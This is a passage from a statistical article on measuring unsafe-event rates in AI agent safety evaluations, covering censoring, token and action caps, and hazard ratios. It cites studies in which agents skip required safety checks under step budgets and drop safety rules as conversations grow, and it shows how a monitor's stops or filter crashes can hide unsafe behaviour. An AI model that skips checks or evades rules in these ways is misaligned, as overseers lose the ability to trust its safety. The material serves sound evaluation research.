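| RI_W | 0.847 (0.844 to 0.849) | 0.490 (0.489 to 0.491) | 0.387 (0.386 to 0.389) |

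According to RI₁, the original data have lost almost no information, although 5 of 23 survival times are censored. A designer who believed this would see no reason to follow patients for longer. The second figure is too high, and the third is worse, because RI₁ rises from 0.552 to 0.694 when more of the data are missing.

### A ratio of variances

RI_W does without the likelihood ratio and compares the precision of two estimates:

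RI_W = V_co / V_ob

Here V_ob is the estimated variance of the log hazard ratio from the observed data. V_co is the variance to expect from complete data, and the analyst gets it by averaging 1/variance over many simulated completions and inverting the average. Since 1/variance is a measure of information, RI_W is observed information divided by expected complete information. Doss's algorithm has four steps:

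1. Fit the Cox model to the observed data. This gives the hazard ratio, its variance V_ob and an estimate of the baseline hazard, and so a survival curve for each version.
2. For each censored case, draw an event time beyond its censoring time. To do so, pick a random number u between 0 and 1, and find the time at which the case's survival curve has fallen to u times its height at the censoring time.
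3. Refit the Cox model to the completed data and record 1/variance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, average the recorded values, and divide 1/V_ob by that average.

The results are much more sensible. For the original data, RI_W is 0.847, which lies between 1 and the share of patients whose deaths were observed (18/23, or 0.783). It makes sense that RI_W is above 0.783, because late events add less information. When only one patient is left, that patient's death contributes a factor of 1 to the partial likelihood whatever the hazard ratio, so it adds no information. The patient with the longest follow-up in these data is one of the five censored cases.

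RI_W is only approximate, however. Doubling the number of patients with empty records should roughly halve the original 0.847 to 0.42, but Doss got 0.387, a difference far larger than the simulation error. Doss warns that RI_W depends on how the variance is estimated, which can matter in small samples, and he gives this as the reason he got 0.490 instead of 0.5. An evaluator with a few dozen episodes should therefore not read much into a difference of a few percentage points.

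RI_W also works for estimates that do not come from a likelihood, and it needs no special treatment for other variables in the model, such as the scenario.

### What went wrong with RI₁?

RI₁ can exceed 1 under the partial likelihood, which Doss attributes to the information that this likelihood omits. The partial likelihood uses information only at the times of observed deaths, while the full likelihood also uses the intervals between them. Completing the data turns censored cases into deaths, so the omitted parts differ between the numerator and the denominator of RI₁. The inequality that keeps RI₁ at or below 1 assumes a full likelihood, so it may not hold here.

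In their *Rejoinder*, Nicolae and colleagues agree that there is a mismatch but explain it differently. The partial likelihood uses only the ranks of the event times, whereas Doss drew the missing times from a distribution that depends on the times themselves. Suppose two unsafe events happened at actions 10 and 11. The event in a new episode would rarely fall between them, but it often would if they had happened at actions 10 and 35. The ranks of the two events are the same in both cases. Doss's ratio therefore uses the event times themselves only in its denominator. Nicolae and colleagues point out that this mismatch would exist even without any censoring, so censored cases cannot be the whole explanation.

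To fix this, they propose drawing the missing data given only the ranks, and using the actual times only to estimate the baseline hazard. They did not recalculate Doss's table this way, so it is unclear from the exchange whether the fix would change 0.552 to 0.5. They also admit that one of their early explanations was wrong.

The six episodes show why the choice of distribution matters. The token cap stopped episode 4 at action 12. If the analyst fills in a later event for it, episode 4 joins the group at risk at action 20, and the factor for episode 5's event changes from r/(1 + 2r) to r/(1 + 3r), even though the evaluator had already observed that event. If the analyst draws the missing event from a distribution that does not match the likelihood, this change can weaken the evidence on average when it should strengthen it. Doss's 23 empty records have a larger effect of this kind because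 each joins the group at risk from the start.

Nicolae and colleagues also warn that RI_W can exceed 1 if the estimated variance is larger with the complete data than with the observed data, as can happen with ordinary least squares. RI_W is safe only if a single model underlies both estimates. They could not determine whether the partial likelihood always meets the weaker requirement of self-efficiency with censoring.

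Pierce and Bellio (2015), in *Beyond first-order asymptotics for Cox regression*, explain part of the difficulty. With censoring, the partial likelihood is the exact probability of the ranks only if a preset number of cases, chosen at random from those still at risk, leaves the study after each event. Neither drug trials nor token caps censor cases this way. But Pierce and Bellio found that standard tests based on the partial likelihood are usually adequate in practice. The main exceptions are models with many other variables relative to the number of events. The dispute is therefore about how to measure lost information, and it gives no reason to distrust the Cox estimate.

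### The same algorithm in later work

Nicolae and colleagues ended their reply with a list of possible thesis topics, including relative information in semiparametric models. These models, like Cox's, combine a few parameters with a curve of unspecified shape. *Information bounds for Cox regression models with missing data* calculates the best possible precision when some explanatory variables are missing, which is a different problem from missing event times.

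Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, later used nearly the same algorithm to study how far a trial's conclusions depend on what happened to censored patients afterwards. Like Doss, they fit a Cox model, draw event times beyond the censoring times and refit. But Doss uses a single fit for all his draws, while Jackson and colleagues refit the model to a new random resample of the patients before each round, so that the draws reflect uncertainty about the hazard ratio and the baseline. Their example is an HIV-prevention trial with 821 women, of whom only 55 became infected during the study. When they assumed that censored women had the same risk as the others, 200 completed data sets together gave almost the same estimates as the ordinary Cox analysis. This is a useful check on any such program, because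 filling in data from the fitted model should not add information.

Atkinson, Kenward and colleagues (2019) come closer to Doss's subject in *Reference‐based sensitivity analysis for time‐to‐event data*. They call an analysis under different assumptions about censored patients "information anchored" if it loses about the same share of information as the main analysis, and they ask that such analyses meet this standard. This stops an analyst from gaining precision just by changing an assumption, but a designer can't use it to decide whether to recruit more patients or follow them for longer.

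### When every episode stops at the same cap

Doss's second step requires a survival curve that extends beyond each censoring time. In a clinical trial, patients who enroll early supply the later part of the curve because they are followed longer. But if every episode is capped at 40 actions, the estimated curve stops at 40.

This problem already arises with the six episodes. The fitted model gives episode 4 a 27% chance of an unsafe event at action 20, because that is the only event after action 12. The other 73% lies beyond action 40, where the curve has no values. For episodes 3 and 6, which reached the cap, the whole distribution lies there. Doss's data have the same gap because the longest survival time is censored, and his description of the algorithm does not cover this case.

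Jackson and colleagues censor such draws again at the end of follow-up. *Imputation of Missing Data for Time-to-Event Endpoints Using Retrieved Dropouts* does the same for drawn times that fall after a trial's closing date. With one shared cap, this rule would return every truncated episode to the data unchanged, so the completed data would equal the observed data and RI_W would be 100%. That is the right answer if the cap is part of the product, but it doesn't show what longer runs would have added.

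Atkinson and colleagues instead give the baseline hazard a mathematical shape, the Weibull distribution, which continues past the last observation. For the hazard ratio, though, the developer does not need to know the shape. Suppose the hazards stay proportional after the cap. If m₀ unchanged and m₁ changed episodes are still running, the probability that the next unsafe event comes from the changed version is

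r × m₁ / (m₀ + r × m₁)

The baseline hazard cancels again. The same formula applies to each later event, with m₀ or m₁ reduced by one each time, so the order of all the later events depends only on r. The Cox model uses only this order, so any continuous baseline hazard gives the same distribution of results, provided that it lets every episode eventually reach an event. Pierce and Bellio use this fact in their simulations by generating event times from any convenient baseline, such as a constant one, and keeping only the ranks.

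In the small example, suppose episode 4 also gets past action 40, so one unchanged and two changed episodes are still running. With r = 0.34, we can calculate without using any times that the unchanged one has a 59% chance of being the next to fail, a 30% chance of being second and a 10% chance of being last.

This simplifies step 2 of the algorithm. For each episode that reached the action cap, the analyst draws a waiting time from an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 for the unchanged version and 1/r for the changed one, and adds it to the cap. For episodes that a token cap stopped earlier, the analyst uses the estimated curve up to the action cap, then makes the same exponential draw if the episode gets that far.

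A shared cap also removes the cause of the dispute about RI₁, if no episode stops earlier for another reason and no events are tied. Every truncated episode was then at risk at every observed event, so filling in its later event adds factors to the partial likelihood without changing the existing ones. The order of the later events has the same distribution whether the analyst starts from the times or from the ranks. The completed partial likelihood is therefore the observed one multiplied by the probability of the later order. Nicolae and colleagues' inequality requires this form, so RI₁ cannot exceed 1.

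With constant hazards, a large evaluation doesn't even need the simulation. Let n₀ and n₁ be the shares of unchanged and changed episodes still running at action t, and λ the unchanged hazard. The information about the log hazard ratio from one pair of episodes, one of each version, is the integral of

λ × r × n₀ × n₁ / (n₀ + r × n₁)

from the start to the cap. For a change that halves a hazard of 0.01, this gives 0.141 with a cap of 50 actions and 0.451 without a cap. The relative information is 31%, close to the average share of episodes with an unsafe event. The 231 capped episodes that Yang and colleagues' formula required for this case are therefore worth about 72 episodes left to run until the event.

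The baseline hazard cancels only if "complete" means without any cap. If the developer is considering a longer cap, the number of events before that cap depends on the baseline hazard after action 50. The next table compares two possibilities for the same change.

| Complete data | Hazards stay the same after action 50 | Both hazards fall to a tenth after action 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cap of 100 | 59% | 92% |
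| Unlimited runs | 31% | 31% |

Doubling the cap would add a great deal of information if the hazards stay the same, but very little if they fall to a tenth. We cannot tell from the capped episodes which is true, and a figure of 31% would be the same in both cases.

The baseline must also be continuous, so that no events are tied. Ohigashi and colleagues show that in a discrete version of the model, the ranking depends on the hazards' overall level as well as their ratio. That level has little effect when the hazard is 0.01 per action.

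### Does the ratio stay the same after the cap?

The order argument requires the hazard ratio to be the same after the cap as before it. Episodes often differ in ways that the log does not record, which can change the ratio among those still running even if the safety change has a constant effect. Suppose that in half of the episodes the agent finds the password at the start and has an unsafe hazard of 0.04 per action, which the safety change halves. In the other half, the agent never finds it. The hazard ratio is 0.5 at the first action. By action 50, most of the episodes where the agent found the password have already failed without the safety change, while more of them are still running with it. The ratio is then about 1.13, so the change appears slightly harmful among the remaining episodes.

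*The causal interpretation of acceleration factors* (2024) reports the same effect in simulations where the treatment cut each individual's hazard to a third. When follow-up was long enough for 60% of treated subjects to have the event, the Cox model gave a hazard ratio of 0.49. Additional random censoring lowered it to 0.45, because late events then counted for less. Longer follow-up moved the estimate further from a third. If agent runs behave like this, capped and complete data give estimates of two different ratios, so comparing their variances does not show how much information the cap has lost. An evaluator can reduce the problem by letting each scenario have its own baseline hazard, but this does not account for differences between runs of the same scenario.

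The causes of failure may change too. In the marshmallow game, Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the reasons that agents gave just before taking the smaller reward. Impulse or craving accounted for 42.6% of failures in the first six steps and 16.0% in the last six, while fatigue and weighing of costs and benefits became more common. A change that prevented half of the impulsive failures and no others would lower the hazard by about 21% early in the game and 8% near the end. This evidence is indirect because an agent's stated reason may not be what made it act, and Bogdanov and colleagues treat these texts as behaviour, not as a view of the underlying causes. Still, a developer has reason to doubt that a hazard ratio measured over the first 50 actions applies to the next 150.

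### Would every episode end in an unsafe event?

The algorithm assigns an event to every censored case. This is correct when the event is death from any cause, and it can in principle be correct for an agent. In Davidov and colleagues' case of one unsafe response in a million, the model would eventually give an unsafe response if it kept answering the prompt with the same risk each time. But with ten responses per prompt, the relative information would be about 0.001%, and the complete data used for comparison would be impractical to collect.

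For most agent tasks the assumption is false, because episodes can end safely. Take the earlier case in which both versions also have a completion hazard of 0.02 per action and the change halves the unsafe hazard from 0.01. With a cap of 50, about 20% of episodes have an unsafe event, the cap stops 25%, and the rest finish. If information is proportional to the number of unsafe events, the three ways of completing the data give very different results:

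- A Cox model for the unsafe event labels finished episodes as censored. The algorithm as Doss wrote it would draw an unsafe event for these as well as for the truncated ones, which gives a relative information of about 20%.
- Drawing unsafe events only for truncated episodes gives about 45%.
- Letting truncated episodes finish safely as well gives about 76%, since only 27% of episodes would ever become unsafe without a cap.

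Only the last figure measures how much information longer runs could add. A developer who relied on the 20% figure would expect removing the cap to increase the information fivefold, but it would increase by only about a third.

The developer can fix this by simulating every kind of ending. Episodes that finished on their own keep their recorded endings, and the simulation randomly assigns each truncated episode either an unsafe event or a completion. The baseline hazard cancels here too if the completion hazard stays a fixed multiple of the unsafe hazard after the cap, for example twice as high in the unchanged version. Otherwise the developer has to assume how both hazards change after the cap, and should try several assumptions to see how much they affect the result.

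## When the cut-off depends on what the agent was doing

The Kaplan-Meier estimate for the six invented episodes assumed that the agent was no more likely to use the password later in episode 4, which the token cap stopped at action 12, than in the other episodes. But the agent may have used up its tokens working out how to log in to the live system. If so, the estimate makes the agent look safer than it is.

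### What independent censoring requires

Censoring is independent if, at every action, the episodes still under observation have the same hazard as all the episodes with the same covariates that have had no unsafe event so far, including those that a cap has already stopped. Covariates are recorded features that the analysis takes into account, such as the version of the agent and the scenario. Jackson and colleagues write the condition as

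h(t | Z) = h(t | C > t, Z)

where Z stands for the covariates and C for the censoring time. Censoring that breaks this condition is informative, because the fact that an episode stopped is then evidence about its risk.

Every event-free episode is either still running or already cut off, so the condition means that the cut-off episodes, taken together, would have had the same hazard as the running ones. Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, prove that the Kaplan-Meier and Aalen-Johansen estimates approach the right answer in large samples exactly when this is true. The condition allows episodes cut off at different actions to differ in their later risk, as long as the differences cancel out at every action. Doss's algorithm needs a stronger condition because it fills in an event time for each cut-off episode. The episodes cut off at each action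 must be representative of all those that were event-free at that action.

Whether the condition holds can depend on the choice of covariates. Suppose half of the episodes take place in a scenario with long documents, where the hazard of an unsafe event is 0.02 per action, and half in one with short documents, where it is 0.005. A token cap stops 80% of the long-document episodes that reach action 25 and none of the short-document ones. The true probability of an unsafe event by action 50 is 43%. A single Kaplan-Meier curve for all the episodes gives 37%, because after action 25 most of the episodes still under observation come from the safer scenario. Fitting a curve for each scenario and averaging the two gives 43%, provided that the cap stops long-document episodes at random.

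*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate survival models, gives a medical version of this example. Tumour grade may affect both survival and the chance of losing contact with a patient, so censoring can be independent within each grade but not overall. The data generally cannot show whether this assumption holds, because nobody observed the censored cases after their cut-off. Law and Jackson (2015), in *Time-to-event studies*, call the assumption untestable and often implausible.

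### What stopped the episode?

We cannot determine from the data whether the cut-off depends on what the agent was doing, but the cause of each truncation is good evidence. The table sorts the usual causes, with time measured in actions. A context window is the most text a model can take in at once.

| Cause | What determines when it happens | Independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Action cap | A number fixed before the run | Yes |
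| Token or cost cap | How much the agent reads and writes per action | Only if this is unrelated to its risk |
| Clock limit | Server load and the commands the agent runs | Yes for server load, doubtful for slow commands |
| Full context window | The length of everything the agent has read and written | As for a token cap |
| Malformed output | The agent's own mistake | Probably not |
| Crash | Faulty hardware, or something the agent did | Depends on the cause |
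| Supervisor's stop | What the agent seemed about to do | No |

Raghu and colleagues made this kind of distinction in 500 episodes of WebShop, an online-shopping benchmark. The agent finished 163 episodes and reached the step limit in 145. The other 192 ended because the software could not read the agent's output. The researchers treat the step-limit stops as administrative censoring, the statistical term for cut-offs set by the study's schedule. They exclude the episodes with unreadable output as informative, because those errors are the agent's own and plausibly related to whether it would have succeeded.

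The classification is sensible, but excluding 38% of the episodes does not remove the bias. The agent kept to the required format in the 308 that remain, and these may differ from the excluded episodes in other ways too. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need other methods, for example inverse probability weighting. This gives extra weight to the remaining episodes that most resemble the excluded ones, so it corrects only for differences recorded in the log.

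Fixed compute budgets do not always censor runs independently when time is measured in actions, although Raghu and colleagues include them among the forms of independent censoring. An agent that deliberates at length before doubtful actions reaches a token limit after fewer actions, possibly just when an unsafe event is most likely.

Evaluators can prevent many truncations caused by malformed output. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an unreadable output uses up one of the model's 20 turns, and the software prompts the model to try again. The episode continues, so the error does not censor it. In some evaluations the problem is negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues had only 15 invalid episodes among the 84,540 in their marshmallow game.

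Crashes are harder to classify because the log may not show them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 45% of its hand-crafted failures, a model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the software then produced a final answer that no agent wrote. Because content filters react to what is in the text, such crashes in a safety evaluation could remove the episodes in which the agent was closest to doing something harmful, and the log would list those episodes as finished.

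A supervisor's stop can hide unsafe behaviour even more directly. Suppose the agent has an unsafe hazard of 0.01 per action, and a monitor halts half of the episodes in which the agent is about to use the password. The observed hazard is then 0.005. If the analyst treats the halted episodes as censored, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the probability of unsafe behaviour by action 50 falls from 39% to 22%, although the agent is no safer. If the same monitor will watch the agent in deployment, its stops are a separate ending, and the cumulative incidence of about 20% correctly describes the agent and monitor together, but not the agent alone.

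### The same hazard in actions and in tokens

A token cap can create an apparent improvement even when censoring is independent within each version. Suppose two versions of an agent have the same unsafe hazard of 0.01 per action and the same cap of 100,000 tokens. The old version uses 2,000 tokens per action, so the cap stops it at action 50, and 39% of its episodes are unsafe. The new version deliberates more and uses 4,000 tokens per action, so the cap stops it at action 25, and 22% of its episodes are unsafe.

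Halving the hazard to 0.005 per action without changing token use would also have given 22%. An evaluator can distinguish these changes by the number of actions in each episode, but not by the two percentages alone. A Cox model with time in actions gives a hazard ratio of 1 for the more deliberate agent, apart from chance variation, because it compares the versions only over the 25 actions that both complete. With time in tokens, the same model gives a ratio of 0.5.

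Both ratios are correct, but they support different claims. The table adds a task that takes 40 actions, with enough tokens to finish it.

| Risk measured per | Old version | New version | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1% | 1% | Each action is as risky as before |
| 100,000 tokens | 39% | 22% | The same spending on tokens leads to fewer unsafe episodes |
| 40-action task | 33% | 33% | Each completed task is as risky as before |

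The new version needs 160,000 tokens for this task, so it never finishes under the cap. Its lower percentage per 100,000 tokens comes entirely from doing less work. A customer who needs the task done would have to raise the cap, and the improvement would disappear.

Clock time raises the same issue. If both versions write 100,000 tokens an hour, the new one has half as many unsafe events per hour. That matters to someone who pays a guard to watch the agent all day, but not to someone with a fixed list of jobs. In most evaluations of a safety change, the developer wants to claim that the agent behaves better in the situations it meets, and the hazard per action measures this most closely. Actions are an imperfect unit too, because an agent that combines five commands into one call could appear five times as risky per action.

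A cap always meets the independence condition when time is measured in the cap's own units. If the analyst measures time in tokens, for example, every episode has the same limit of 100,000, whatever the agent does. Switching to tokens therefore removes the bias from informative censoring, but the analysis then estimates the hazard per token instead of per action. It also does not help when episodes have several caps, since an action cap would fall at a different token count in each episode. Reporting the hazard per action together with the average number of tokens per action lets readers work out the hazard per token as well.

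### Agents that know their limit

A fixed action cap meets the condition even if the agent knows about it. But the result then holds only for that cap, because knowing the cap can change the agent's behaviour long before it stops the run.

Suppose an agent knows its action limit. Its hazard, the chance that an action makes a so-far safe episode unsafe, is 0.001 per action but rises to 0.005 in the last ten actions because the agent skips checks to finish in time. With a limit of 50 actions, about 8.6% of episodes become unsafe. With a limit of 200, 4.9% become unsafe by action 50 and 21% by the end. A developer who tested the agent with the 50-action limit and applied the average hazard from that test to 200 actions would predict 30% instead of 21%.

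Some work suggests that agents do behave this way. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that a strict step budget can force an agent to choose between failing its task and skipping a required check. In a travel-planning test, their agents followed fewer rules when episodes ran beyond fifty steps and when tools were unreliable, but the test did not isolate the effect of knowing about a limit. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) includes guidance that advises a shopping agent with a strict step budget against extra clicks to verify a product before buying it. Similar guidance in a safety test could lead an agent to skip the check that prevents an unsafe event. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of risky behaviour in agents, uses time as a source of pressure, with deadlines graded from none to less than ten minutes.

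A direct experiment found little effect, at least on task success. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a token cap from the effect of telling the agent about it. In the main test, an open model attempted 136 small program-repair tasks four times each under each of five conditions. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts at a repair. One condition used a placebo, a neutral sentence about as long as the sentence telling the agent its budget.

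| Added sentence | Cap enforced? | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 73.5% |
| Budget | no | 76.5% |
| None | yes | 53.5% |
| Placebo | yes | 60.7% |
| Budget | yes | 57.9% |

Enforcing the cap without mentioning it lowered success by 20.0 percentage points. Announcing the cap appeared to recover 4.4 of those points, but a placebo sentence recovered 7.2. Compared with the placebo, announcing the cap changed success by −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), and by −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2) when the cap was tighter. A running countdown did no better than a neutral message at each turn, with success rates of 58.0% and 58.7%. Without the placebo, the 4.4-point improvement would have looked like an effect of announcing the cap, although any added sentence might have produced it.

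Given these results, announcing a token cap probably does not have a large effect on this kind of task, but it could still affect safety. The experiment counted solved tasks rather than unsafe events, and the tasks gave the model few opportunities for shortcuts. Nabi and colleagues also point out that agents can count their remaining turns exactly but cannot easily track their token use. A known action cap might therefore have more influence. The placebo described the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations, which may have affected the model's behaviour. A safety study would need several neutral sentences as placebos, including some that do not mention a test.

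In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that agents are poor at estimating how much of their budget they will need. They recorded runs by five models in four environments, including software repair and running a warehouse. They replayed each run, stopping at every turn to ask the same model how much more of its budget it would use, or whether finishing had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated their remaining use more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. If agents act on such estimates, a known token cap may have little effect on their behavior until late in the episode, when the hazard could change suddenly.

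Lin and colleagues also calculated that stopping a run as soon as the model called its task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That trade-off may be acceptable in a test of ability, but in a safety evaluation this rule would be a form of informative censoring, because an agent that has run out of legitimate options may be the most likely to use the password.

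An agent's rank can change with the step limit even if the agent doesn't know the limit. *SceneActBench* (2026), in which agents work on three-dimensional scenes, scored its runs at checkpoints from 10 to 150 steps. Scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points over this range, and the order of the agents changed. Safety rankings could also change if one version of an agent takes its risks early in a run and another takes them late. Testing at the deployment limit avoids this, and the agent should get the same information about the limit in the test as it will get in use.

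### Running truncated episodes again

An evaluator can check how much a time or step limit mattered by raising it and running the agent again. Statisticians have no such check after a clinical trial closes, because they cannot repeat a patient's life with a longer follow-up.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a benchmark that requires them to label millions of records cheaply. Ten models each attempted three tasks twice, with a budget of 5 million tokens per run. The budget ended 21 of the 60 runs, eight of them before the agent had delivered the required output. The researchers repeated all 21 from the start without enforcing the budget. They still told the agents about it, so the agents had the same information as before.

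The larger budget helped some agents a great deal. On detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On judging whether products match a search, GPT 5.6 Sol's score rose only from about 0.20 to 0.27, roughly half of what it scored when it answered each query separately. Across the benchmark, the number of runs that scored clearly below the same model answering query by query went from 48 to 47, so for most agents the budget was not the main reason for poor results.

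A rerun can also show that a failure was logged under the wrong cause. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, gave 11 models the same prompt under two output limits. Eight returned invalid output when limited to 1,500 tokens but valid output when limited to 8,000. An evaluator who saw only the runs with the lower limit might have classified these failures as malformed output, although the limit caused them.

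One of the eight needed 77.7 seconds, longer than the 60-second timeout in Sarkar's software, which recorded slow answers as connection failures. An earlier version of the study had concluded that two model families were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew this finding and mainly suspected the timeout, but could not confirm the cause because the provider had retired the models. The test used one prompt and one attempt per limit, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

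Evaluators can extend a truncated episode by restoring its saved state, including the files, the conversation and anything else the agent has changed, and letting the agent continue. Alternatively, they can start a new episode of the same scenario with a higher limit. Restarting is easier, but replacing only the truncated episodes with new ones can badly distort the results.

The earlier example shows why. The agent finds the password in half of the episodes and then has an unsafe hazard of 0.04 per action. With no limit and no other ending, 50% of episodes would eventually become unsafe. A cap of 50 actions stops 57% of the episodes, and in most of those the agent has not found the password. Resuming the stopped episodes gives the correct total of 50%. Restarting them gives the agent a new chance to find the password in each one, which raises the total to 72%.

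The distortion arises when finding the password depends on luck within a run. If it depends only on the scenario, rerunning the scenario gives the same outcome, and the total is again 50%. An evaluator who cannot resume episodes should use the higher limit to rerun either all of them or a random sample chosen regardless of how they ended. Sonthalia and colleagues replaced only the runs that had exhausted the budget, so their improvements combine the effects of more tokens and a second attempt.

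*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) provides evidence that the two methods measure different things. The study ran an agent many times from saved points along 47 failed attempts at software repair, 18 of which had reached a step cap. The median success rate from the start was about 50%, because the study had selected tasks of middling difficulty. The decisive step, where the attempt lost its chance of success, came at a median of 28% of the way through, and never at the last step. Resuming such an attempt at its cap would probably lead to another failure, while a new attempt would succeed about half the time. The study concerns failed repairs, and unsafe events may not follow the same pattern.

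An agent that was told to expect 50 actions has planned for 50, so resuming its run and extending it to 200 does not show how it would have behaved with 200 from the start. Testing that requires a new episode in which the agent is told the longer limit. Several continuations from one saved state are also not independent episodes, since they share everything that happened before the cut-off.

### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

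When a log has no saved states or reruns cost too much, the developer can use a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation under different assumptions about the truncated episodes. Jackson and colleagues multiply the hazard of each censored case by a chosen factor from its cut-off onwards. They call the logarithm of this factor γ (gamma). The usual assumption of independent censoring corresponds to a factor of 1, or γ = 0. The data contain no information about γ, so the developer varies it to find out how large it must be to change the conclusion.

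Suppose an evaluation runs 300 episodes of each version, with a cap of 50 actions. Every episode of the old version runs until an unsafe event or the cap, and 39% have one. The new version has a hazard of 0.006 per action, but 40% of its episodes that reach action 25 stop there because the context window is full. The table shows the estimated probability of an unsafe event by action 50 if those episodes had continued.

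| Hazard after the cut-off, relative to episodes still running | New version unsafe | Difference from old version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never unsafe) | 21% | 18 points lower |
| 1 (independent censoring) | 26% | 13 points lower |
| 2 | 30% | 9 points lower |
| 5 | 39% | none |
| Unsafe at once | 56% | 16 points higher |

The improvement stops being statistically significant if the truncated episodes were about twice as risky as the others, and it disappears if they were about five times as risky. The first and last rows are the extreme cases, with all of these truncated episodes scored as safe or as unsafe.

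Whether a factor of two or five is plausible depends on why the episodes stopped. If servers failed at random, any factor far from 1 would be hard to believe. A supervisor who intervenes at signs of trouble could easily produce a factor above five. A full context window lies in between, since an agent may fill it by reading a long but harmless file or by searching folder after folder for a password. Atkinson and colleagues also insist that the assumptions should reflect the reason for censoring. They report that trials commonly keep the usual assumption for the control group and vary it only for the new treatment. This protects against an overly favourable verdict on the treatment, and the table protects against one on the new version of the agent in the same way.

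In Jackson and colleagues' HIV-prevention trial, some conclusions were more sensitive than others to the assumption of independent censoring. The analysis had censored 165 women when they became pregnant and another 142 when the researchers lost contact with them. Pregnancy and infection can both result from unprotected sex, so the censored women may well have been at higher risk. Jackson and colleagues tried values of γ from −3 to 10, and younger women had a higher risk of infection at every value. The link between alcohol and infection weakened steadily as γ rose. The link between infection and having recently moved to the area held under small departures from independence but not large ones. All the results changed less when Jackson and colleagues altered the hazard only for the women censored because of pregnancy.

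Their simulations suggest that moderate departures may do little harm when events are rare. In data resembling the trial, multiplying the hazard after censoring by 2.7 hardly affected the ordinary Cox analysis, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time. For one of the two hazard ratios, this coverage fell to 66% when the hazard was multiplied by 20, and to 10% when it was multiplied by about 150. An agent evaluation with more frequent unsafe events would probably be more sensitive to such departures, because a higher hazard after the cut-off would add many more events.

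Large values of γ can also make results look more precise than they are. The confidence intervals in the HIV trial narrowed as γ rose, because the method filled in more infections and the analysis counted them as events, even though no one had observed them.

A developer who saved the episodes' states can replace most of this guesswork with a small experiment. In the example with the full context window, about 100 episodes of the new version stopped at action 25. Suppose the developer picks 50 of them at random and resumes them for up to 25 actions each, with a larger context window. About 7 should become unsafe if they have the same hazard as the other episodes, and about 26 if their hazard is five times as high. The test takes at most 1,250 actions, compared with more than 20,000 for the original evaluation.

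## Whether the safety change multiplies the hazard by a constant

The Cox model and the earlier sample-size calculations assume proportional hazards, meaning that the safety change multiplies the hazard by the same number throughout an episode, even if the hazard itself rises and falls. Whether this is realistic depends on how the change works and which episodes the developer analyses together.

### Changes that last and changes that wear off

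A check before every action could plausibly produce a constant ratio. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse (2026)*, an agent plans each step, can run an explicit safety check, and then acts or refuses. If the check stops half of the unsafe actions at every point in the run, the hazard ratio stays at 0.5. But the agent decides when to run the check, so the ratio also depends on whether it checks as often at action 80 as at action 8. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control (2026)* removes that uncertainty for a robot arm, because its software stores the position of an obstacle outside the conversation and verifies every route before the arm moves.

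A warning in the agent's instructions is less likely to have a constant effect, because the agent may follow it less reliably as the conversation grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a list of rules early in a scripted debugging session and tested later whether they still obeyed. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it kept including a required incident number throughout. Violations rose with the number of tokens in the conversation, not the number of turns, and repeating the rules in time restored compliance. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any conversation length. All of the rules concerned formatting, so the experiment shows that models can stop obeying a prohibition as a conversation grows, but not how quickly they would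 stop obeying a safety rule.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested actual safety rules, such as asking for approval before deleting emails. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only earlier in a long conversation. The figure was 1.0% in each of the other three conditions, which had a shorter history or repeated the rule with the task. If a safety change is a rule like this, its hazard ratio probably starts low and rises towards 1 as the run goes on.

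The ratio would also rise if the change acted only at the start. For example, a reviewer who has to approve the agent's initial plan can prevent unsafe actions that the agent intended from the outset, but not the use of a password that the agent finds at action 30 after an unexpected error.

### The average ratio depends on the cap

A Cox model fitted to such data still gives a single hazard ratio, which is an average over the actions at which events occurred. Changing the cap changes which actions are included, and so changes the average.

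Suppose the unsafe hazard is 0.01 per action, no task finishes by itself, and a warning halves the hazard for the first 25 actions and then has no effect. The table shows the percentage of unsafe episodes, the average ratio, and the number of episodes needed for 80% power by Schoenfeld's formula. The last column repeats the earlier figures for a change that halves the hazard throughout.

| Cap | Unsafe without the warning | Unsafe with it | Average hazard ratio | Episodes needed | Episodes needed if the effect lasted |
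|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 actions | 22% | 12% | 0.50 | 386 | 386 |
| 50 actions | 39% | 31% | 0.72 | about 850 | 213 |
| 100 actions | 63% | 58% | 0.83 | about 1,470 | 128 |

Longer episodes reduce the number of episodes needed if the safety change's effect lasts, but increase it if the effect fades, because later events then add only noise. If a developer planned 213 episodes with a cap of 50, expecting a hazard ratio of 0.5, the evaluation would have a power of about 29%.

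A test with a shorter cap needs fewer episodes, but it isn't necessarily better, because it measures the warning's effect over fewer actions. If customers will run the agent for 100 actions, the warning prevents unsafe events in only about 5% of episodes, but a test capped at 25 actions would suggest that it prevents nearly half of unsafe events.

### Scenarios with different hazards

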